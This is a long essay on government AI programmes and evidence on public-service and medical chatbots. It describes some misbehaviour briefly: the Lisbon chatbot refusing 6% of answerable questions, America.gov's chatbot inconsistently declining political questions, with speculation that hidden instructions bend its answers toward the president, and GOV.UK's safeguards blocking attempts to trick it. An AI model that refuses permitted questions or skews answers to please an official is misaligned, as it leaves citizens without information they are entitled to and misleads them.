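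The free version may come with adverts, since someone has to pay for the answers if users don't. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has been introducing advertising to ChatGPT. Adverts are more worrying next to advice on debt than next to a recipe, where they are a minor nuisance, because people asking about debt are attractive customers for expensive lenders and in a poor position to refuse. Users would also have reason to wonder whether the adverts influenced the answers, even if they never did.

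Pierre-Carl Langlais, a French AI researcher who co-founded the AI company Pleias, compared the Maltese deal to the free credits that Amazon and Microsoft used to build their cloud businesses: "offering a ton of credits and then you're locked". Emerging Europe adds that Malta can't easily move its citizens to a competitor after building a national programme around one company's product.

This worry seems overstated for individuals. A person can switch to a rival chatbot in a minute and lose little except their chat history and some habits, whereas a firm that has built its software around Amazon's servers faces an expensive move. Maltese residents can also choose Microsoft, and the university's course teaches ethics and general principles, so the government could keep the course and pair it with a different product. The state is easier to lock in. Microsoft's representative at the Maltese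 launch said the country had begun introducing Copilot across the public service the year before. Moving thousands of officials to another product is much harder than moving one resident. Estonia's schools would have a similar problem, since their app runs on ChatGPT Edu. Estonia has tried to keep its options open by talking to both OpenAI and Anthropic from the start, and a representative told The Innovator that the programme would negotiate with a European supplier as soon as one had a suitable model.

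### Publicly owned AI

A government could avoid much of this by owning the model. An essay on the American security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, makes that case for Canada. The country is already spending C$2 billion over five years on its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, and the essay proposes using the money for a model that the public builds, funds and controls, instead of using it to attract private capital.

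The essay mainly argues that a public body would make difficult decisions in the open, including how to handle violent conversations with a chatbot and what to do about copyright and medical use. OpenAI had flagged violent conversations between ChatGPT and the person who later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Some employees wanted to alert the police, but the company overruled them. After the shooting, an OpenAI representative met the provincial government and didn't mention the conversations.

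The essay's working example is Apertus, which a group of Swiss public institutions released in September 2025 with federal funding. Anyone can use it and build on it for free. According to the essay, Apertus is a year or two behind the big companies' models but good enough for the vast majority of uses.

Portugal's government portal, gov.pt, has had a chatbot supplied by a large technology company since January 2025. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) at the University of Lisbon describe a rival they built, which finds passages in the same government web pages but runs an open model, Gervásio 70B, on local machines. They asked both chatbots 146 questions, including how to report an archaeological find, then repeated them in a wordier form. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 5 against a correct answer.

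| System | Direct questions | Wordier questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local model, 70 billion parameters, with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Commercial gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Same local model without retrieval | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Local model, 8 billion parameters, with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 |

(Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

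The two leading systems look about equal. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which the Lisbon team's own model is derived from, so the scores may slightly favour the local system. The local chatbot also wrongly turned away 6% of the questions it should have answered because it misclassified them as unrelated to public services. It was slow too, and on ten specialised processors it could take half a minute to produce about 75 words with 100 people using it at once, and nearly a minute and a half with 500. Branco and colleagues call the system affordable but don't give its cost in euros.

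"Sovereign" is also only partly accurate, because the American company Meta makes Llama. Meta can't switch off a copy that runs in Lisbon, but if it stopped releasing open models, Portugal would have to find another model to build on or pay to train its own.

Critics of public AI proposals usually argue that commercial models perform better, and the Portuguese results partly support them. The small local model did badly even when it was given the right pages, so retrieval can't make up for a weak model. But once the local model was large enough, the commercial chatbot had no clear advantage. This makes sense for questions whose answers are already on a government page. It is much weaker evidence about a parent describing a child's symptoms, where there may be no page to copy from and being a year or two behind commercial models could matter a great deal. A public chatbot that people find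 worse than ChatGPT will also struggle to attract users, since they can use ChatGPT instead.

I therefore expect public ownership to make most sense for narrow services with official answers. It may not increase trust, because it replaces doubts about a company's motives with doubts about the government's.

### Who is left out

Malta's course is free, but taking it requires an electronic identity account, an internet connection, two spare hours and reasonable Maltese or English. Each requirement excludes some people, often those who could use help with benefits or medical forms. The totals Schembri gave parliament don't show how many participants were old, poorly educated or new to the internet, so it is impossible to tell how well the scheme reaches these groups.

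More than 91% of students in a Maltese education authority's survey used AI every week, according to Illum's *Aktar minn 91% tal-istudenti jużaw l-intelliġenza artifiċjali kull ġimgħa*. The 46.5% figure for the whole population may include people who use AI only occasionally, in which case the gap in weekly use would be even larger. Yet several of the state deals are aimed at the young. Malaysia's stops at age 30, and those in Estonia and Greece go to schools. Such schemes do little for older people who have never tried AI, though there are good reasons to teach teenagers to use it well.

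One advantage of working through schools is that pupils don't have to hear about the scheme and apply. Estonia made accounts available to 99% of its upper secondary schools, but it began with general schools, and vocational students had to wait until the following year.

Language can also put people at a disadvantage once they have access. In the Lisbon tests, a Llama model given extra training in Portuguese scored 3.53 on direct questions without retrieval, against 3.29 for the original model. Portuguese has more than 200 million speakers, and companies have much less commercial reason to do this for Maltese. A resident who asks in Maltese may therefore get a worse answer than a neighbour who uses the same free subscription in English.

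Malta's parish sessions are the most direct attempt to reach people whom an online course would miss. Brincat acknowledged that the sessions mainly reach older and Catholic residents, and MDIA plans to extend them to local councils. A trainer with a laptop can help someone without a computer complete the course, but that person will still have no computer at home for their year of ChatGPT Plus.

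## How accurate are government information assistants?

GOV.UK Chat answers about nine in ten questions accurately by its builders' own measure. Outside testers have still found mistakes that could cost people money, often because an answer left out a condition.

### One question, from search to reply

In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which writes tax guidance for people on low incomes, asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back their "heating payment" (LITRG, *The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). The official name is the Winter Fuel Payment, and pensioners may have to pay it back if their total taxable income is over £35,000.

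GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, so it has to find a rule before it can explain it. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), before anyone asks a question, the team filters GOV.UK's content to favour authoritative and current pages. It then splits each page into sections and keeps the headings attached, so that a sentence about a £35,000 threshold stays linked to the payment it applies to. If the page has an old figure, the reply will be wrong even if every later step works. Splitting can also separate a rule from its exception.

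A filter first blocks inappropriate questions. A language model then sorts the rest into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK can answer. The model may wrongly reject a question, as the Lisbon chatbot did with 6% of those it should have answered. It may also accept a question that lacks a crucial detail. GOV.UK Chat can now ask the user to clarify, and here it would have helped to ask whether the pensioner had any other income.

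Next, the system searches for relevant sections using an embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the question and finds the sections whose numbers are closest, so "heating payment" can lead to a page about the Winter Fuel Payment. It then reorders the results using weights that GDS chose for different types of document, so that current guidance comes near the top. If the right section doesn't make the shortlist, the model writes the reply without it.

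That model has instructions to use only GOV.UK guidance and to give a partial answer when the guidance doesn't cover the whole question. It can still apply a rule to the wrong figure, which seems to be what happened here. The reply began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." This is wrong if other taxable income takes the person's total over £35,000. The search probably worked, because the reply then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the correct guidance.

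Another filter checks each reply before the user sees it. GDS describes this filter mainly as protection against inappropriate or unsafe output. It let through the reply to the pensioner, perhaps because that reply included the right rule and only misapplied it.

The reply links to its source, but this helps only people who open the link. LITRG worries that someone will read the first line and think they have a definite answer.

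### What GDS found in its pilots

GDS ran two public pilots before it released the chatbot to everyone with the GOV.UK app.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers that GDS reviewed | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. GDS credits its data scientists and improvements in the underlying models. It changed the search, the instructions and the model over the same period, so the two scores don't show how much each change helped.

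Subject experts and automated tools, some of them language models, assess the answers. They count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. An answer with four correct steps and one missing could fail, so the remaining 10% is not a hallucination rate. But GDS is evaluating its own work, and the average doesn't distinguish between trivial and serious errors. Omitting a minor step and wrongly telling someone that they owe no tax would each count as one inaccurate answer.

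The chatbot also left 12% of the questions within its scope unanswered. If the accuracy score covers only the questions it answered, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer and 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one. GDS would rather give no answer than a misleading one, which seems right for a service that people use to decide whether to claim a benefit.

Replies took 10.7 seconds on average. GDS found that the newest models were more powerful but slower, and it put accuracy first. In tests, users were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster replies. GDS could show the beginning of an answer before the model finishes the rest, but would first have to redesign some of its safeguards, presumably because they check the complete answer. During the pilots, those safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful reply.

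The survey results are much weaker evidence. The 73% who found the chatbot useful and the 64% who were satisfied match 33 and 29 of the app survey's 45 responses. With a sample that small, the true share who found it useful could be from about 59% to 84%, and that assumes the respondents were typical users, which people who answer surveys often aren't. The write-up also gives no trust score, so readers can't tell whether people trusted the chatbot more as it became more accurate.

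### What outside testers found

The results from LITRG's questions were less favourable, at least for tax, though the chatbot did well when asked whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest needed to file a tax return. It gave the correct £10,000 threshold for savings income, mentioned that other factors could still require a return, and explained how the tax authority collects tax from people who don't file one.

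When asked about giving a house to a sister, the assistant wrongly replied that no capital gains tax would arise. The tax system generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the owner could face a large bill. Someone who relied on the answer might give the house away and learn about the tax only afterwards.

LITRG's results suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%, though LITRG used a much smaller sample than GDS and didn't give a score. Inaccuracy on tax matters especially because, according to GDS, tax was among the topics people asked about most after the soft launch, along with benefits and driving and transport.

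Many people will ask a general chatbot the same questions instead. GDS says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but doesn't publish those assistants' scores. The closest independent evidence is *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), an audit by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, and its American collaborators. It tested 11 models on questions about British public services.

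Researchers collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model use them to write 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers. The questions imitated how people of different ages, incomes and levels of education might ask for advice on forums such as Reddit. Most of the models tested answered 7,355 of the questions, while OpenAI's four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500. The models had no access to a search engine or to GOV.UK, so they answered from what they had learned in training.

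Another language model broke each answer into separate claims and checked them against the facts in the reference answer. The score combines precision (P), the share of the model's claims that matched, with recall (R), which is the number of matching claims divided by the number of reference facts, up to a maximum of 1:

score = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference answer has five facts and a model makes eight claims, four of which match. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8, and the score is about 0.62 out of a possible 1.

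| Model | Mean score | Median score | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% |

The gap between mean and median is the most important result. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored about 0.96 or higher, so a user who tried a few questions would probably be impressed. But the published spread of its scores implies that the worst quarter averaged below 0.5. Majithia and colleagues call this a "long tail" and consider it a barrier to relying on the models, because users have no way to tell which kind of answer they have received.

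The Open Data Institute illustrates these low scores with examples. One model told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, which it isn't. Another wrongly said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order. A parent who believed this could pay for an unnecessary court case.

Every model in the audit declined to answer fewer than 2% of questions, whereas GOV.UK Chat leaves about 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. Asking the models to be brief didn't solve the problem. When Majithia and colleagues also showed them three sample answers to imitate, six of the 11 models gave shorter answers, but five of those six scored lower than before.

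The scores are probably too high. The reference answers averaged about 500 characters, enough for only a modest number of facts. Claude's answers contained nearly 17 more claims than the reference answers on average, yet scored 0.87. If those claims were all different, most of the extra ones can't have matched anything in the reference answers. The judge, a small Llama model, may have accepted claims that the reference answer didn't support, although Majithia and colleagues found that its verdicts agreed well with human ones in a sample of 100 outputs.

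The 0.87 score also can't be compared directly with GOV.UK Chat's 90%, because 0.87 is an average score for partial matches, while 90% is the share of answers that met every standard. The audit is better evidence that a model's memory is an unreliable source for rules about benefits, which is the reason for adding a search.

### Official pages or the open web?

An assistant can search only pages that an institution has approved, or it can search the whole web. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The service is government-funded but editorially independent, and the university was reviving it before an August 2026 referendum on whether to resume talks on joining the EU.

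The researchers generated 287 questions that covered the public debate. Google's Gemini models answered each one twice, once using about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013, and once using a web search with instructions to prefer reputable sources and avoid blogs and partisan sites. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the 574 answers, marking each on seven criteria and flagging any source they considered unfit.

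Reviewers judged that 91.5% of answers from web search addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of those from the approved articles. When the articles didn't cover something, the model usually returned a message saying so instead of a made-up answer.

The sources were the weak point of web search. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they read, and 87 of their 110 flags were for untrustworthiness rather than irrelevance. Common complaints were that a page was partisan or an opinion piece. Reviewers flagged sources in only 6% of the answers based on approved articles, but they could flag those articles only for being out of date, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Most flags also reflect just one reviewer's opinion of an answer, since two reviewers independently flagged a source in the same answer only six times.

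Among answers that addressed the question, accuracy was similar, at 89% for the approved articles and 85% for the web, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers considered 87% of the answers from the approved articles and 72% of those from the web fit to publish after minor edits. Combined with the answer rates, this means that for every 100 questions, web search produced about 66 publishable answers and 26 that needed more work. The approved articles produced about 42 publishable answers and 6 that needed more work, but left 52 questions unanswered.

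Which is better depends on what happens to people who get no answer. A refusal delays them if the service sends them to a helpline, but it may do them more harm if they give up or ask a general chatbot instead.

Readers can't easily spot the answers with bad sources, because answers with flagged sources addressed the question and avoided hallucinations about as often as the others, and read about as well. In a separate experiment, adding a list of trusted websites to the model's instructions raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%.

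The sources cited also varied between tests. In the reviewed system, web search never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the separate experiment, which used the same model and questions, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The two tests differed mainly in their required citation format and their timing, a few days apart. A government that checks its chatbot's sources once can't assume they will stay the same after an update.

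The trade-off should be milder for questions about benefits. GOV.UK Chat also searches only approved pages, yet it answers 88% of in-scope questions because it has tens of thousands of current pages instead of a few hundred old articles. Official guidance is also the authority on who can claim a payment, but nobody has that authority on whether Iceland should join the EU. Einarsson and colleagues warn that restricting an assistant to approved sources gives editorial power to whoever keeps the list, though this is a minor concern for passport fees compared with a referendum, where it is serious.

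### When the official page is wrong

Restricting a chatbot to government websites doesn't ensure that it has good information. The team behind New Zealand's government portal, Govt.nz, piloted an assistant that answered from a selection of official sites. In the study, 85% of participants found it more efficient than their previous way of looking for government information, but it struggled when the content was outdated, inconsistent or badly organised. It sometimes used an old page when a better one existed, because the team hadn't given it clear rules about which sources to prefer.

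GDS's weights for different types of document are meant to solve this problem, but they can't help when two current pages contradict each other or when the only page on a subject is out of date. In those cases, someone has to fix the pages. The New Zealand team found that the assistant could reveal duplicate and contradictory content, and suggested that agencies use it to test their websites. This could be one of the more dependable benefits of such a project, since fixing the pages also helps people who never use the chatbot.

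The assistant in the pilot also sometimes tried to fill in forms or work out whether people were eligible for something, which confused users and duplicated tools that agencies already had. The team concluded that an assistant should guide people to those tools rather than replace them.

### America.gov

On 29 September 2026, President Trump launched America.gov, a website where people can ask a chatbot about US federal benefits, forms, fees and deadlines. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). People can use it without an account, speak their questions in English, Spanish or French, and upload a letter from an agency to ask what it means.

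For now, the site only provides information, so it can explain how to apply for Social Security retirement benefits but can't submit the application. The government plans to let people complete forms, applications and renewals on the site in 2027, including passport applications and enrolment in Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for older people. Trump signed an order at the launch that requires agencies to help with this, but Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, says it is unclear whether or when the site will work as advertised. The change would make errors more harmful, because a person can check a wrong answer about a deadline but may not notice a wrong entry on a form that the software filled in.

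Most of the early testing concerned politics rather than services. When reporters asked about the 2020 election, the chatbot contradicted Trump's claim that he had won. Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert (2026) reported in *Trump touts America.gov, but its AI answers undercut many of his statements* that it began declining such questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The next morning, it declined to answer Lotz (2026) but gave a colleague in Arkansas the correct result, she wrote in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*. It was answering her again by the time she published that afternoon. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that the chatbot had stopped answering some political questions but still contradicted Trump on others.

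The explanation may be innocent. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a question on the borderline of what the model treats as political might get an answer one time and a refusal the next by chance. The site also uses two models, Gemini from Google and Grok from Elon Musk's company, and may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. But Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation that evaluates AI, said hidden instructions could also be aligning the answers with what the president wants. Lotz asked an agency about those instructions, but it had not replied when she published.

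The inconsistency matters even though few people will need America.gov to tell them who won an election. Two people who ask the same question about an ordinary service such as Medicare should get the same answer. GDS's criteria for evaluating GOV.UK Chat include consistency, accuracy and completeness.

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), a doctor, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other topics, and found that it got some right and some wrong. Gounder notes that the answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. An assistant that follows official sources faithfully will repeat their mistakes, and checking its answers against the same sources won't reveal them. These were spot checks in the chatbot's first two days, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate to compare with GOV.UK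 Chat's.

### What residents wanted in Atlanta

People want more than accuracy from a government chatbot. Atlanta's 311 service, which residents use to report non-emergency problems such as potholes and missed rubbish collections, added a chatbot in 2023. In *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, mostly residents, and analysed 144 user comments from the city's own survey.

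The interviewees' most basic complaint was that the chatbot didn't understand them. It matched keywords instead of using a language model, so people had to guess the right terms and choose from long lists. "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?" one user asked. Another had to report a sidewalk problem as a street problem to open a case. All the interviewees were confused when the chatbot asked which city they were in. They entered "Atlanta", but the question was about their municipality, and the metropolitan area has 140 of them.

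A language model would probably handle much of this better, but it wouldn't fix the next complaint, that people couldn't find out what had happened to their reports. The chatbot showed only whether a case was open or closed. Residents wanted to know which department had it, what stage it had reached and when to expect a result. A city official told the researchers that the system automatically closed cases from the chatbot at a deadline, even if nobody had dealt with the problem. The chatbot could therefore report a case's status in the database correctly and still mislead the person who had reported the pothole.

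Residents also wanted to reach a human from within the chat when the chatbot failed. Some suggested that it show how many neighbours had reported the same problem, so they would know they weren't alone and might be encouraged to press the city for a repair. Residents were less interested in a chatbot with a human manner, and one participant said he would call 311 if he wanted that.

The interviewees were unusually interested in civic life, and people who never attend a community meeting might care less about their neighbours' reports. The chatbot also handled only 2.58% of 311 requests in 2024. But some GOV.UK Chat users had a similar wish. They wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, which that service doesn't yet offer. GDS hopes eventually to pass such users to the right department within the same chat. For someone whose payment hasn't arrived, a transfer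 could be more useful than an accurate explanation of how payments work.

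## Does free AI medical help improve people's health decisions and care?

In a randomised study using models from 2024, people who asked a chatbot about a medical problem made no better decisions than people who looked it up in their usual way. Newer models do well on written medical cases, but performance on such cases turned out to be a poor predictor of how well people do when they use a chatbot. Tools that check clinicians' work have improved notes and treatment plans, but so far have had no clear effect on whether patients recover.

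### People with a chatbot and people without

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,298 British adults, run between August and October 2024. Each person was asked to imagine having the symptoms described in one or two of ten cases, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They chose the care they needed, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering.

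The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The researchers also gave the same cases directly to the models.

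| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | just under half | about 43% |

The first figure in the bottom row follows from the finding that the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The second is the average for everyone in the study, because the groups didn't differ significantly in the care they chose. Every group did better than the 20% expected from guessing, but tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

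These results come from 2024 models, which are now outdated. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since dealt with some of the concerns it raised (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). This is a fair point about choosing the level of care, which even the models alone got wrong almost half the time. It is less convincing about identifying conditions, because the 2024 models could already identify them on their own, but the people using those models still got them wrong.

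### How the right answer got lost

The models named a relevant condition in about 95 of every 100 cases when working alone, but in only about 69 in conversations with people. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that the user's first message left out important symptoms in 16. In seven of those, the user added more later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but in the other nine the user didn't.

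People can't be expected to know which symptoms matter. Doctors spend years learning what to ask, but these chatbots mostly just answered what users wrote. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes.

A larger loss came after the chatbots had mentioned a relevant condition. They did so in about 69 of 100 conversations, but people included one in fewer than 35 of 100 final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. People then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions barely better than chance.

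The models also made mistakes. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a brain bleed. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Bean told Riddle that only one of them had described the headache as the worst of their life. In another conversation, the chatbot gave someone in Britain a partial American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

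The usual ways of testing medical chatbots would have missed most of this. The researchers tested the models on questions about the same conditions from a standard set based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%. Using a second language model to play the patient didn't help much either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each case didn't predict which cases real people would find hard.

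The study's participants were calm and could copy from a tidy written description of their symptoms, which favoured the chatbots because a person in pain has no such description. But the comparison was also a hard one for the chatbots, since the control group had the NHS website, a free and well-written source that many countries lack. A chatbot might add more where people have nothing like it.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

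OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to help people judge how soon to see a clinician. This is a form of triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where they should get it. Within weeks, a team at Mount Sinai in New York published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

The team wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who thought the symptoms were nothing serious. For each of the 960 resulting messages, ChatGPT Health chose one of four options, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also told 65% of the patients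 who could safely have stayed at home to seek care, usually by booking an appointment.

Newspapers and broadcasters widely repeated the 52%, but it comes from 64 responses to variations on only four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. It seems to have had more trouble with emergencies that were still developing than with obvious ones. In the asthma case, it could point out that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, and still advise waiting.

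OpenAI objected to how the study tested ChatGPT Health. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company also said that ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it while work on its safety continued. The test did forbid follow-up questions, but Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real patients leave things out, so a system that fails on complete descriptions is unlikely to do better on incomplete ones.

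An Australian team put part of this dispute to the test. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 descriptions to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used four formats, and rewrote the descriptions in a patient's words for two of them. The share of emergency responses that the scoring counted as not urgent enough depended heavily on the format:

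| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Exam style, one of four options | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own words | One letter only | 21% |

The free-text answers looked worse largely because of how they were scored. A typical reply to the diabetic patient was to check blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or couldn't be checked. Two of the six models also served as judges, matching each reply to one of the four options, and they often chose "within 24 to 48 hours". Every free-text miss was of this kind. A doctor who reviewed a sample of 23 answers considered 20 safe, and disagreed with the original study that the asthma patient had to go to hospital at once.

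I think the replication shows that nobody should quote 52% as the rate at which AI misses emergencies. But it doesn't clear ChatGPT Health of missing them, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test that product, which OpenAI doesn't offer in Australia. It also doesn't show what patients do with conditional advice such as "Go if your ketones are high." That advice is reasonable, but the Oxford transcripts give little reason to assume that people will pick out the important half. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is one in which the model can ask questions and get answers.

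The Mount Sinai study also found that ChatGPT Health showed its crisis banner inconsistently, a problem unrelated to the format of the answers. The banner, which gives a crisis line, is supposed to appear when someone mentions suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the message also contained normal blood test results. Ten of 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts never triggered it. It was also less reliable for patients who had thought of a method than for one who hadn't, when it should have been more reliable.

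More recent models still vary a good deal. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmarking study of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 rated 8% of high-risk cases too low, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Each percentage is based on 50 responses, so 8% is four responses. No patients took part, so these figures are comparable to the "models alone" row of the Oxford study, not the row for people using a model.

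### A second opinion for the clinician

When software advises a clinician, someone with training describes the problem and judges the answer. The best-studied example is AI Consult, a tool built with OpenAI's GPT-4o by Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. As the officer fills in the patient's record, AI Consult reads it in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice the officer can ignore, and red opens a warning the officer must read before continuing but doesn't have to follow.

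Penda reached this design by trial and error. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The team also found that warnings had to arrive before officers explained the plan to the patient, because changing it afterward was awkward.

In the first large study, Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent physicians checked the records of some of them for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14. These figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits without the tool and a treatment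 error in more than half.

Patients reported a much smaller difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, so a more independent test would be useful.

That test came out in summer 2026. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients. Researchers from a Kenyan medical institute led the trial, though the paper's authors included some Penda staff. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

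Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without AI and 90 with it, while another contributed 401 without it and 1,088 with it. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics rather than the effect of AI.

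The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible and could still be worth having, because the model cost four cents per patient. If it prevented five failures per 1,000, each would cost $8 to prevent, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the software. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient.

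Rare and serious mistakes are much harder to study. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her spot a child's condition she would have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and began treatment. A trial of 9,691 patients is too small to show how often this happens. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. The trial could also miss rare harms, so the absence of any injury linked to the tool is only mildly reassuring.

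### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

The trial did find clear improvements in the medical records. Experts reviewed 2,000 of them, and those written with AI Consult were more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. A better plan should help the patient, so the trial's finding of little improvement in recovery needs explaining.

Part of the explanation is that most people who visit a clinic with a fever or a cough get better regardless of the treatment plan. Penda's standards were also fairly high before it introduced the tool. And officers often disregarded all or part of the tool's advice. Of 1,000 red warnings that experts reviewed, 92% were safe and appropriate or mostly so, and 4% were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts judged that 72% of the officers'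 decisions on whether to follow it were not justified.

A study in Nigeria suggests another explanation, that reviewers who only read the notes overrate the improvement. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers at two clinics in Kano examine 660 patients. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model, and revised it. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient. Later, the physician graded the worker's two plans without being told which one the AI had influenced.

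The health workers liked the advice, and in response they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to the physicians' own. The effect on laboratory testing was also mixed. The advice led workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative.

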